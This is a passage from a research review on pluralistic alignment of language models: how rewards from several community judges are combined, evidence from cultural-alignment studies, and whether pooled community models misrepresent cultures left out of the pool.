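If the reward is the average rating, the exemption wins, whether or not the developer weights the agents by population. If each agent votes for its favourite, full closure wins with two votes out of three. If the reward is the lowest rating, which protects the worst-off community, weekend closure wins. The developer can also keep three separate rewards and train the model to give each community's preferred answer on request. The model would then recommend full closure when speaking for the centre or the suburbs, and the exemption when speaking for the villages.

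Each rule has a weakness. Averaging treats a 9 from one agent as equal to a 9 from another, although one agent may use the ends of the scale more. A vote ignores the strength of preferences, so the centre's slight preference for full closure over the exemption (9 against 8) counts as much as the villages' extreme preference for the exemption (10 against 0). Protecting the worst-off gives each agent close to a veto. For example, if the villages' agent lowered its rating for weekend closure from 6 to 3, the exemption would win instead. Separate rewards avoid these problems, but somebody has to specify a community before the model can answer.

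Developers often collect choices between two answers instead of ratings. The usual reward model assumes that the probability of choosing answer y₁ over y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. If the agents' choices count in proportion to population, 60% favour full closure over the exemption, which gives a difference in reward of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the ideal trained model recommends full closure with probability σ(0.41/τ). With τ = 1, that is 60%, which matches the population. With τ = 0.1, it is 98%. A reward model can therefore record a divided population accurately, and training can still produce a model that almost always takes the majority's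 side.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) tested several rules for combining judges' scores, including the average, the minimum and the median. Each judge was a preference model for one of 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and empathy, trained on comparisons made by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Crowdworkers preferred a Llama 2 7B model trained with these judges to one trained with a single preference model. But the rules performed almost the same, with differences indistinguishable from noise.

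This is weak evidence that the rule wouldn't matter for communities. Some of the principles correlated fairly strongly, and when judges mostly agree, every rule tends to pick the same answer. The tests also compared answers using a single overall preference, either from a standard dataset or from GPT-4 Turbo, so they couldn't show whether a rule had harmed a particular group. Williams notes that a weighted average of rewards is equivalent to a single reward. Separate judges may make that reward easier to build, but averaging their scores gives no community special protection.

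### What a single winner leaves out

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to answers that many people accept but that don't rank first. One of its examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and at first Singapore, was formed in 1963. If training rewards only one date, the model may learn to leave out the other.

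Twenty Malaysians judged answers to prompts based on topics from Malaysian forums and social media. Each prompt had three answers, written by different language models, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. They could accept any number of the answers, including none. The final data covered 107 prompts and 321 "preference events", each consisting of one person's judgements on one prompt. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one answer that most participants accepted.

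Picking winners also made support for the answers look more uneven than it was. Answers in position A won 57 prompts, those in B won 36, and those in C won 14, but they had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively.

These figures show that choosing a single winner loses information, but they don't show that the lost answers represent different cultures. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each judgement had been random, with an independent 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported answers. Chance may also explain position A's lead. Ties are common with three raters, and if A won every tie, random judgements would put it first on about 56 of the 107 prompts. That would still be a problem for training, because the reward would depend on the order of the answers.

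The participants' written reasons are better evidence of cultural differences, and Chua and colleagues give examples of discarded answers that reflect a coherent local, practical or cultural viewpoint. But they assigned participants to prompts at random, not by ethnicity or region, and didn't train a reward model, so we can't tell from the study which communities would lose out or how far training would amplify the loss.

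### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, did train models on differently combined feedback. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, collecting 27,375 ratings in total. On about 85% of the 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, raters gave different scores for the same quality. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the results:

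| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each pair | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater per pair | −0.146 |
| Only pairs with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Some of the differences probably come from the amount of data, since requiring full agreement leaves only about 260 pairs. But averaging worked much better than picking one rater, even though both leave a single rating per pair. An average partly reflects a minority's objection. If three people rate an answer's toxicity as 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3.

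Finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more, by 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with yes-or-no ratings. Models trained on toxicity alone reduced it by 0.243, but those trained on both toxicity and emotional awareness reduced it by only 0.159 and showed no significant gain in emotional awareness.

The choice of raters had smaller effects. Training on women's feedback led to toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Feedback from liberals led to emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than feedback from conservatives, and feedback from White participants led to scores 0.046 higher than feedback from Black participants. GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores, so they don't show which model each group would prefer. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so their feedback may have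 given the models less to correct.

Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity in every group. An agent that gave one toxicity rating for all women would hide most of this disagreement, as majority voting does.

### Rewarding a model for covering several views

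The rewards described so far measure how much the judges like an answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* instead rewards a model for how many different views its answer contains. The reference views come from ValuePrism, the dataset behind Value Kaleidoscope. A language model generated them, and people later reviewed them. Near-duplicates were then removed and new views added where necessary, so each situation has at least five.

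The small model first learns a format from examples written by a larger one, Qwen3 14B. It lists the perspectives and then summarises them for the user. In the next stage, each answer receives a reward with three parts:

R = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that match one in the answer. A fine-tuned sentence-comparison model measures how similar two perspectives are, and a pair counts only if each is the other's closest remaining match and their similarity passes a threshold. This one-to-one matching prevents a single vague sentence from covering several perspectives. Uniqueness is the share of listed perspectives that aren't repetitions. The format part is worth at most 0.2, and an answer with near-duplicate perspectives loses all of it. Suppose there are five references, and an answer lists four perspectives, of which three match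 and two are paraphrases of each other. Coverage is 60%, uniqueness is 75% and the paraphrase cancels the format part, so the answer earns about 0.9 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.1. (The actual training awards the first two parts in steps, so the exact number would differ.)

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

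Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Over thousands of prompts, the model learns to present several perspectives even when the user doesn't ask for them. It can do this without a pool or a separate main model.

The uniqueness reward addresses the padding problem with value coverage. Without it, answers kept growing as training pushed the model to match more references. Too much weight on uniqueness was also harmful. When uniqueness counted as much as coverage, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on situations with five references fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

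The paper compared the trained models with *Modular Pluralism*'s six community models, using Qwen3 14B as the main model:

| System | Entailment score | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| *Modular Pluralism*, Qwen3 14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The entailment score comes from new situations in the dataset the models trained on, so they had practised producing this kind of perspective, but the pool had not. OP-Bench is a fairer comparison because it uses separate social and political questions. There, two of these trained models still beat the pool, but Qwen2.5 3B fell behind it, and GPT-5.4, with only a prompt, did best. Length doesn't seem to explain the trained models' success, since the untrained, prompted models tended to write longer answers.

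The quality of the reward appears to be crucial. Qwen2.5 3B scored only 30.1 on the five-reference situations when the reward used an ordinary sentence-comparison model and no one-to-one matching. Ali and colleagues had much less success with GRPO. On the same combined ratings, it reduced toxicity by 0.020, while direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, reduced it by 0.159. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but a less precise reward is one plausible explanation.

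None of this involves judges who represent communities. The reward depends entirely on the reference perspectives, and the paper acknowledges that these may favour the values of majority groups. If the reference perspectives on divorce omit a religious minority's view, an answer gets no credit for including it.

### Rewarding a model for following a country's norms

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tie the reward to particular countries. They kept 62 World Values Survey questions whose most common answers differed between countries and which GPT-4o labelled as closely related to cultural values. They sorted the questions into eight themes, such as religion and work ethics, and turned each country's most common answers into statements. One statement for Turkey is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. Together, these statements form the norm pool,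 which contains no agents.

For each training question, the system finds the closest theme and retrieves the country's statements on it. GPT-4o-mini then compares the model's answer with them. The reward is −1 if the answer contradicts any statement, +1 if it supports at least one and contradicts none, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive. GRPO uses these rewards to train Qwen2.5 3B. Zhao and colleagues used 500 questions for each of nine countries, and trained one model per country and one for all nine.

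They compared the results for high-resource countries, which include the United States and China, and low-resource countries, which include Bangladesh and Iraq. The survey score is 100 × (1 − Jensen-Shannon divergence) between the model's answers and the country's. The moderation score measures how well the model detects offensive or biased text in each country's language:

| Method | Survey, low-resource | Survey, high-resource | Moderation, low-resource | Moderation, high-resource |
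|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.7 | 73.1 | 40.4 | 41.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one model for all | 79.1 | 79.8 | 40.7 | 43.2 |
| CultureRL, one model for all | 82.6 | 82.9 | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| CultureRL, one model per country | 81.4 | 78.0 | 47.1 | 49.4 |

CultureRL improved both scores in low-resource countries, and on average it beat ordinary fine-tuning there. But the survey scores overstate the progress because the norms came from the same survey. On moderation, a more independent test, the shared model gained about 6 points in low-resource countries and 7.5 in high-resource ones, though its score for Bangladesh fell from 45.6 to 43.6.

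The "low-resource" group is also mixed. Its reported averages match those of Argentina, Bangladesh, Iraq and Turkey, and the original model's survey score was only 1.4 points lower for these four countries than for the other five. All nine countries were included in fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method would work for a country that was left out.

The reward also favors the majority view within each country. If India had been one of the nine countries and its norm had followed the Pew survey, an answer defending divorce would have received −1, although about a third of Indian adults don't call divorce morally unacceptable. CultureRL may make a model sound more typical of a country but worse at representing people there who disagree with the majority.

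### Can an automated judge stand in for people?

A reward from an automated judge is useful only if the judge detects what people from the culture would notice. Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's judgements with human labels for 101 answers and found 81% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71. This agreement is reasonably good, but all the answers concerned Chinese norms. GPT-4o-mini has probably learned much more about China than about Iraq, so its accuracy could be lower for the countries where developers most need a substitute for local raters.

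*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, with a benchmark of 6,448 prompts for Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Regional teams wrote prompts that combine a short text with an image. In one, a user asks whether to give someone a clock. The gift is harmless but taboo in Chinese culture because the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. People from each place rated models' answers separately for safety and cultural appropriateness.

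Agreement among the human raters varied widely:

| Raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh and Singapore | above 0.91 |
| Korea, English prompts | above 0.9 |
| Korea, Korean prompts | about 0.5 |
| India, Pakistan and Taiwan | 0.35 to 0.65 |

High agreement among raters doesn't necessarily mean that a whole country agrees. Bangladesh had only three raters, and Singapore's were divided into Malay and Tamil language groups, with no group for its Chinese majority. Where agreement was low, no judge could match every rater, and training a judge to match the majority would again discard the other raters' views.

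The benchmark's automated judge combines language models from different families, with an extra model to break ties. After the developers refined its instructions using human corrections, its accuracy on cultural appropriateness rose by 18.9% in relative terms. But when it evaluated models that rarely commit violations, it missed 61% to 68% of those that people had found. Parrish and colleagues recommend it for triage and analysis, not as a replacement for human judgement.

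Such a judge would be more dangerous in training than in evaluation. An evaluator that misses two-thirds of violations makes a model look better than it is. If the same judge supplied the reward, it would discourage only the violations it detects, and the model could learn to produce more of the others if they earned good ratings. Adding more judges may not help if they miss the same violations. In one example, three leading models all mistook camphor cubes, which are poisonous, for sugar when answering a user in Tamil. Developers could reasonably use automated judges to find doubtful cases for local people to review, but the evidence doesn't support using them alone to train a model for a culture in which nobody has checked the judges.

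### Has anyone trained a model with community agents as judges?

None of the works compared here has done so:

| Work | Source of the judgements | Several community agents as judges? | Trained a model on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | Malaysian participants | No | No |
| Ali and colleagues | American and German participants | No | Yes |
| Williams | Preference models for 12 principles | No | Yes |
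| *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* | Similarity to reference perspectives | No | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | One model comparing answers with national norms | No | Yes |
| Parrish and colleagues | Human raters and a group of general models | No | No |

They therefore provide no direct evidence that the design works. Williams uses the most similar method, because separate AI judges supply the reward. CultureRL has only one judge, but is closest in content because that judge applies different norms for different countries. A direct test would train the same model twice, once with a pool of community agents as judges and once with a single general judge, using the same number of judgements. Members of each community would then rate the results. Before training, the researchers could check the agents against real preferences from several countries, such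 as those in the Community Alignment dataset.

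## What evidence is there that these systems fail on unseen cultures?

The claim that methods using feedback from several communities struggle with unseen cultures comes from *Cultural Palette* (Yuan, Di and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a competing system. The January 2026 revision keeps the claim. *Cultural Palette* cites *Modular Pluralism* as its source, but that paper has no experiment designed around cultures held out of the pool of models. *Modular Pluralism* does report results for seven countries, where a pool trained mostly on American text improved results most for the United States and least for Nigeria. It also describes an experiment that added an Asian or an African model to the pool.

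A weaker version of the claim follows from how these systems are designed. A community without an agent can't get one until somebody collects its texts and fine-tunes a new model, and Yuan and colleagues object to this inflexibility too. Only testing can show whether the system's answers about that community are worse in the meantime.

### Unseen by which part of the system?

A culture can be absent from the pool of agents that represent communities. It can be absent from fine-tuning, if nobody used its texts or survey answers to adapt any model in the system. It can also be absent from pretraining, in which case even the main model has learned almost nothing about it.

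If Nigeria is missing only from the pool, the main model can still draw on the Nigerian newspapers, novels and forum posts in its pretraining data. So can the community models, because each began as a general chat model. Neither has such text to draw on for a culture missing from pretraining, but survey benchmarks hardly ever test this case, because communities with almost no online text rarely have survey results to compare a model with.

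### Results for seven countries

*Modular Pluralism* reports the Jensen-Shannon distance between the system's answers and each country's survey answers in GlobalOpinionQA. The table below averages these distances over four main models: the aligned and unaligned versions of Llama 2 13B and ChatGPT. The last column averages the four relative reductions.

| Country | Plain model | With the pool | Reduction |
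|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.33 | 0.24 | 25.8% |
| France | 0.35 | 0.27 | 23% |
| Germany | 0.35 | 0.27 | 22% |
| Japan | 0.37 | 0.29 | 20% |
| India | 0.35 | 0.28 | 19% |
| Argentina | 0.35 | 0.29 | 17% |
| Nigeria | 0.34 | 0.30 | 9.3% |

Nigeria had the second-lowest distance of the seven countries without the pool and the highest with it. Its developers attribute the difference to the pool's training texts, which come from American news outlets and from subreddits with mostly Western content. That explanation fits the countries at the top and bottom of the table.

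This explanation fits the countries in the middle less well. The six other countries had no agents of their own, so all were unseen by the pool, yet five still gained between 17% and 23%. Japan gained more than Argentina, although Argentina is arguably closer to the West. With aligned ChatGPT as the main model, India gained more than the United States (33% against 29%).

Much of Nigeria's poor result comes from Llama 2 13B. With the pool, the unaligned version's distance from Nigerian answers rose from 0.274 to 0.296, and the aligned version improved by only 4%. The two versions of ChatGPT improved by 17% and 24%. The unaligned Llama model had less room to improve because 0.274 was already its lowest distance for any of the seven countries. Averaging also spreads a model's answers more widely, which can hurt a model whose answers are already about as spread out as the population's.

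The comparison with a plain model also overstates the pool's benefit, because the plain model, unlike the pool and the prompted model, was not given a sentence naming the country. Compared with the prompted model, the average reduction in distance is about 19% for the United States and 6% for Nigeria. For unaligned Llama 2 13B, the prompt alone lowered the distance for Nigeria to 0.260, so adding the pool made the result clearly worse.

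These figures are reasonable evidence that an American pool benefits countries unevenly, but weak evidence about unseen cultures in general, because the pattern at the bottom of the table depends on one country. The paper also gives no margins of error, and the countries may differ in which questions they were asked. Most importantly, the table can't show how well the system would have done with a Nigerian agent. The paper's experiment with adding an Asian or an African model comes closer to testing the effect of a missing agent, since it compares the same countries before and after the addition.

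### Does a more international pool do better?

If the American texts were the main problem, a pool trained on texts about the whole world should match global surveys better. *Modular Pluralism* tested such a pool, using CultureBank, a collection of cultural knowledge gathered from online communities. Its developers divided the texts by continent and fine-tuned one community model on each part. They then compared the original political pool, the cultural pool, and a mixed pool containing both. The results for ChatGPT were:

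| Test | Political pool | Cultural pool | Mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value coverage (higher is better) | 29.0% | 25.8% | 37.8% |
| Steering by value (higher is better) | 73.0% | 60.5% | 78.3% |
| Steering by group, OpinionQA (marked lower is better) | 0.346 | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| Moral scenarios (distance, lower is better) | 0.153 | 0.140 | 0.136 |
| Country surveys (distance, lower is better) | 0.316 | 0.322 | 0.300 |

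The cultural pool did slightly worse than the political pool on the country surveys, even though it had models for continents that the political pool did not cover. This counts against the idea that a missing agent is the main cause of error. The cultural pool may have done worse because CultureBank describes customs, while the surveys cover politics and values. For example, a model can learn how people in Kenya greet their elders without learning what they think of their government.

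The mixed pool did best on four of the five tests, but it had more members than either of the other pools. Some of its advantage could come from averaging or summarising more comments, whichever cultures they represent. A mixed pool with the same number of models as the others would have separated the effect of pool size from that of cultural mix. The country survey score is also an average over all countries, so it doesn't show whether results improved for the countries that had lacked an agent.

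The OpinionQA row is also inconsistent with the paper's main results. Those results report accuracy on this test, and aligned ChatGPT with the political pool reaches 56.4%. The comparison of pools labels lower scores as better and gives 0.346 for the same system, which is neither that accuracy nor the corresponding error rate. The numbers may be distances that the paper doesn't define, which would fit its statement that cultural models hurt performance on American surveys. If they were accuracies, they would mean that cultural models help.

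The corresponding results for Llama 2 13B are even harder to use because of the apparent copying error mentioned earlier.

### How Cultural Palette works

Yuan and colleagues propose a system with one community model for each of five continents: Africa, America, Asia, Europe and Oceania. It is meant to answer for individual countries by combining these models, without training on any country's data.

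The training data starts from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models. GPT-4o answered 7,805 questions from PRISM five times, once for each continent, producing 39,025 answers. It then criticised each answer using Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which are scales such as individualism versus collectivism, and revised the answer for up to three rounds. For each continent, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the same chat model to imitate the answers written for that continent and to prefer them to those written for the other four.

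The main model is a blend of these five models. When a question arrives, a gate compares the model's internal representation of the prompt, h, with its representations of five short descriptions, such as being a chatbot about Africa. These descriptions form the columns of a matrix W, and the gate turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1:

g = softmax(hW)

The system then uses the weights to average the continent models' feed-forward layers, which are the parts of a language model that process each token separately:

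F = Σ g₍c₎F₍c₎

The other layers are the same in every model. Suppose a question about Nigeria scores 2 for Africa, 1 each for Europe and America, and 0 for Asia and Oceania. The weights are then about 0.50 for Africa, 0.18 each for Europe and America, and 0.07 each for the other two. Nobody trains the gate on examples from Nigeria, so these weights depend on associations the chat model already has.

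All five continent models also write a draft answer, whichever country the question is about. The main model reinterprets the drafts from the target country's point of view and then gives its answer, with a probability for each option.

In one example, the system is asked whether New Zealanders consider freedom or equality more important. The answer is freedom in the American and Oceanian drafts, equality in the African and Asian drafts, and "don't know" in the European draft. The final answer is freedom, which about 67% of New Zealand respondents chose. The African draft is about African cultures, but the other four are directly about New Zealand, so they read more like guesses about the same country than reports from separate communities.

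### What Cultural Palette's results show

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on GlobalOpinionQA with 18 countries. The scores below are percentages, with 100 for a perfect match:

| System | Llama 3.1 8B, all 18 countries | Llama 3.1 8B, four African countries | Llama 3.1 8B, Nigeria | Qwen2.5 7B, all 18 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.8 | 65.0 | 66.8 | 61.2 |
| Prompted | 66.4 | 66.7 | 68.5 | 61.6 |
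| Routing | 72.9 | 73.4 | 78.8 | 69.3 |
| *Modular Pluralism* | 73.8 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| Cultural Palette | 75.9 | 75.4 | 77.1 | 73.6 |

Cultural Palette has the best average score with both models, by 2.1 points with Llama (75.90 against 73.82) and 4.1 with Qwen. The paper also claims that Cultural Palette beat every baseline in all 18 countries, but its own table contradicts this. At least one baseline scored higher in Brazil, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Australia with Llama, and in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe with Qwen.

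The text of *Cultural Palette* also overstates the gains in Asia and Africa, where it says earlier methods struggle. It reports improvements with Llama of 3.73 and 5.28 points, but averaging the countries in the table gives about 2.7 and 3.8 points over *Modular Pluralism*. The gains over routing, the strongest baseline in both regions, were only 1.4 and 2.0 points.

*Modular Pluralism* had its lowest score in Nigeria, which seems to confirm the earlier result. But routing, which also relies on community models, had its highest score there and beat every other system. If the two baselines shared a pool, a lack of useful comments in that pool can't fully explain *Modular Pluralism*'s low score, and the way it combined the comments must have mattered too.

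*Modular Pluralism*'s improvement over the plain model also varied in ways that a lack of non-Western agents doesn't explain. With Llama, the smallest improvements were in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya (2.7 to 4.1 points), but Zimbabwe gained 16.6. With Qwen, Ethiopia lost 1.5 points, and the next-lowest results were in New Zealand (+0.3) and Australia (+3.2). Those two countries should not be especially underrepresented in the English-language news and Reddit posts used to train the agents. Ethiopia is the only country where results were poor with both models.

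The table also has smaller problems. The row for one of the Qwen baselines, a single model trained on all the continents' data, is identical to the row for prompted Llama in all 18 countries, so it is almost certainly a copying error. The definition of the score is also unclear, because the text describes it as using Jensen-Shannon distance, but the formula subtracts the divergence from 1 and never takes the square root. The average distance for Cultural Palette with Llama is about 0.49 if the formula is right and 0.24 if the text is right. The second figure is closer to the distances in *Modular Pluralism*. The gap between the two systems is about 0.02 on either reading.

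### A correlation near zero

The most striking evidence against *Modular Pluralism* is its score on a second measure, the Pearson correlation between a system's answers and the survey results. Yuan and colleagues report 0.555 for Cultural Palette and −0.044 for the older *Modular Pluralism*, which they take to mean that *Modular Pluralism* generalises poorly.

Correlation and distance can disagree. Suppose a country's answers split 50%, 30% and 20% across three options. A prediction of 30%, 40% and 30% is fairly close, with a distance of about 0.18, but its correlation with the real answers is −0.19 because it gives the largest share to the wrong option. A prediction of 40%, 32% and 28% has a perfect correlation of 1 even though all three shares are wrong. Wu and Bodhwani therefore warn that correlation can't establish that a model matches the real frequencies.

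Still, a correlation near zero would be a serious failure, because it would mean that *Modular Pluralism* reached its score of 73.8 mostly by spreading its probabilities across answers, with almost no information about which ones people preferred. But Yuan and colleagues compare only the two systems on this measure. The plain model's correlation might also be near zero, in which case the pool would not be the cause. Both systems have low correlations in Kenya, Ethiopia and India, but the older system is also behind in Russia, China and Ukraine, so the problem doesn't look confined to particular cultures. The reruns on health questions and on the original datasets also showed that this pool's scores can vary a great deal between research groups.

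Yuan and colleagues attribute the result to *Modular Pluralism*'s use of "country-specific supervision", which they say suffers from sparse data and overfitting. They conclude that learning about continents and transferring that knowledge to countries works better than learning about countries directly. However, *Modular Pluralism* describes no training on individual countries, and the country appears only in the prompt. Unless Yuan and colleagues changed the baseline, their comparison doesn't include a system that learned about countries directly.

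### Were the 18 countries unseen?

Cultural Palette has an agent for each continent represented among the 18 countries, but none for any single country. Its fine-tuning data also comes from GPT-4o, whose pretraining probably included a good deal of information about all of them. On its own, GPT-4o averaged 71.9 on the same survey questions and scored 72.2 for Nigeria, more than *Modular Pluralism* did with Llama. Some of GPT-4o's information about Nigeria and Kenya is likely to end up in the thousands of answers it generates from an African perspective. The experiment therefore tests whether a smaller model can apply this information to particular countries. To test Cultural Palette on an unseen culture, Yuan and colleagues would have had to remove the African model and its training data, then ask about Kenya.

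GPT-4o was also instructed to emphasise what was unique to each continent and to remove any overlap between them. Yuan and colleagues show that the resulting answers form five distinct clusters, whereas the original PRISM data overlaps, and they consider this separation an advantage. But the instructions would produce some separation even if people on different continents largely agreed. The continent-level scores in a further test measure how closely a system's answers match GPT-4o's, so they can't show whether GPT-4o misrepresented a continent.

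Cultural Palette also changes the main model, which *Modular Pluralism* leaves alone. When Yuan and colleagues removed the blended main model but kept the five continental drafts, the average with Llama fell to 70.6, below *Modular Pluralism*. Cultural Palette's advantage therefore can't be due to the drafts alone.

### Studies that leave whole countries out

Better-designed tests exist for single models. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on World Values Survey results from 46 countries and tested them on countries left out of training. One test group contained all eight African countries in their data, including Nigeria, Kenya and Ethiopia. The other contained 11 medium-GDP countries from several continents. Nigeria and Morocco were in both groups. They also held back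 some of the questions.

For each question, the model receives the country's name and the answer options. Its prediction is the set of probabilities it assigns to the first token of the answer. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real answers and this prediction.

As a control, Cao and colleagues also replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one. If a model does just as well with the wrong country, it has learned how people answer the question in general and nothing about the country. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher is better:

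| Test | Before fine-tuning | After, random country named | After, correct country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, training questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-GDP countries, training questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

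On new questions, the model did no worse on the African countries it had never trained on than on the countries it had (0.783 against 0.777). The same was true of all seven models in the study. This is the clearest evidence so far that a system need not do badly on a country missing from its fine-tuning data.

The Llama and Vicuna models did worse on new questions than on new countries. Cao and colleagues' results for the three models based on Qwen mostly show no such difference, although they say it held for every model. For instance, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.781 on training questions and 0.803 on new ones for the African countries.

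Most of the improvement had little to do with individual countries. For Africa, the score on the training questions rose by 0.231, and 0.176 of that remained in the control, where the prompt named a random country. On new questions, 0.162 of the 0.194 gain remained. Naming the right country did help, but much of what the model learned was how people tend to answer this kind of survey. The answers of all the tested models, fine-tuned or not, also varied less between countries than the human answers did. A model can therefore score well on an unseen country by giving answers typical of the world as a whole, if the country's opinions are not too unusual.

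On questions from Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, which was not used in training, the fine-tuned Llama model scored 0.767 for ten of the training countries and 0.755 for the medium-GDP countries it had not trained on. Both scores were about 0.615 before fine-tuning. The gap between the two groups is small, but the two groups of countries may have answered different questions.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports a similar result for groups of people. It introduces SubPOP, a collection of opinion surveys 6.5 times larger than earlier datasets of its kind, and reports that models trained on it generalise well to subpopulations left out of training. Part of the evaluation uses OpinionQA, which covers only Americans, so that part tests unfamiliar groups within a country that is very well represented in language models' training data.

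Both studies used a single model that learned from many groups. Such a model can learn, for example, that religious countries tend to answer several questions in similar ways, and apply this to a country it hasn't trained on. In a pool, each community model learns from only one community's texts, so it can't learn patterns by comparing communities. The good results for held-out countries may therefore not carry over to pools.

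The three tests also left Nigeria out in different senses:

| Test | Did the pool have a Nigerian agent? | Did fine-tuning cover Nigeria? | Did pretraining cover Nigeria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Modular Pluralism*, political pool | No | Not deliberately | Almost certainly |
| Cultural Palette | No, but it had an African one | Probably, through GPT-4o's answers about Africa | Almost certainly |
| Cao and colleagues | There was no pool | No | Almost certainly |

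### How to test the claim fairly

A fair test would compare three systems on the same questions about the same country: the main model with a good prompt naming the country, the pool without an agent for the country, and the pool with one. If D is the distance from the country's survey answers, two differences matter:

benefit of the pool = D(prompt only) − D(pool without the agent)

cost of absence = D(pool without the agent) − D(pool with the agent)

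Suppose the distances for Kenya are 0.34 with only a prompt, 0.31 with a pool that lacks a Kenyan agent, and 0.27 with a pool that has one. The pool without a Kenyan agent would still improve on the prompt by 0.03, but adding the agent would improve the result by another 0.04. In the seven-country results in *Modular Pluralism*, the pool reduces the distance for Nigeria by about 0.02 on average, but increases it by 0.04 for unaligned Llama 2 13B. These results don't show how much better Nigeria would do with its own agent.

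The pools with and without the Kenyan agent should have the same number of members, since adding any comment may change the result. Researchers could replace the Kenyan agent with a copy of the same chat model that has had no community training. They should also vary how many agents they remove. A pool without a Kenyan agent may still have one for Tanzania, which makes the test easier than removing every agent for East Africa. Cao and colleagues made their test demanding by leaving out a whole continent.

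Wu and Bodhwani point out that holding out questions tests a different ability from holding out groups, so a good design would hold out each separately and then both together. They also warn benchmarks with different names may share survey data. For example, a system fine-tuned on the World Values Survey may have trained on some of the answers in GlobalOpinionQA. Cao and colleagues reduced this risk by using only the Pew questions.

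Holding a country out of pretraining is much harder. Researchers could use a small model whose training data is public and filter out texts about one country, but this would be expensive and some texts would slip through. A cheaper precaution is to use surveys conducted after every model involved was trained, including any model that generated the fine-tuning data. Questions on which opinion has changed, such as divorce in Kenya, would be especially useful, because a model that had only memorised the older figures would get the newer ones wrong.

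Evaluations should also include the random-country control for every system and test whether the system preserves differences between countries. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another support a policy, a model that predicts 50% for both is off by only 10 points in each country but misses the entire 20-point difference between them. Wu and Bodhwani refer to a 2026 measure called Cultural Divergence Preservation, which detects both this flattening and the opposite error of exaggerating differences.

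Fixed-option surveys mainly test the distributional mode. Testing the steerable mode would require members of the missing community to judge whether an answer given in their name is faithful. Testing the Overton mode would also require them to supply the views a good answer should contain, because a list written by a language model may omit the same views that the pool omits.

All the countries should answer the same questions where possible. In the Pew data that Cao and colleagues used, Nigeria has 1,044 questions and Czechia 212, so differences between countries could partly reflect which questions were asked. The number of countries matters even more. If the distance for one country varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15, 400 questions are enough to estimate its average with a standard error of 0.0075. But more questions about Nigeria can't show whether Ethiopia or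 Bolivia would have the same problem, so researchers should leave out many countries in turn. If most of these countries get worse answers without their own agent than with it, a missing agent does make answers worse. If those answers are also worse than the ones the system gives without consulting the pool, people in those countries would be better off if it didn't consult the pool at all.

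## Why would a culture outside the pool be misrepresented?

Leaving an agent out and putting it back would show whether its absence makes answers worse, but not why. One cause is how the system combines comments. In the distributional mode, arithmetic limits what an average can express. The failures described below for the steerable and Overton modes are inferred from the procedures and haven't been tested. Other causes, such as scarce text, are separate from how comments are combined. Researchers have measured several of these, but mostly in single models rather than pools.

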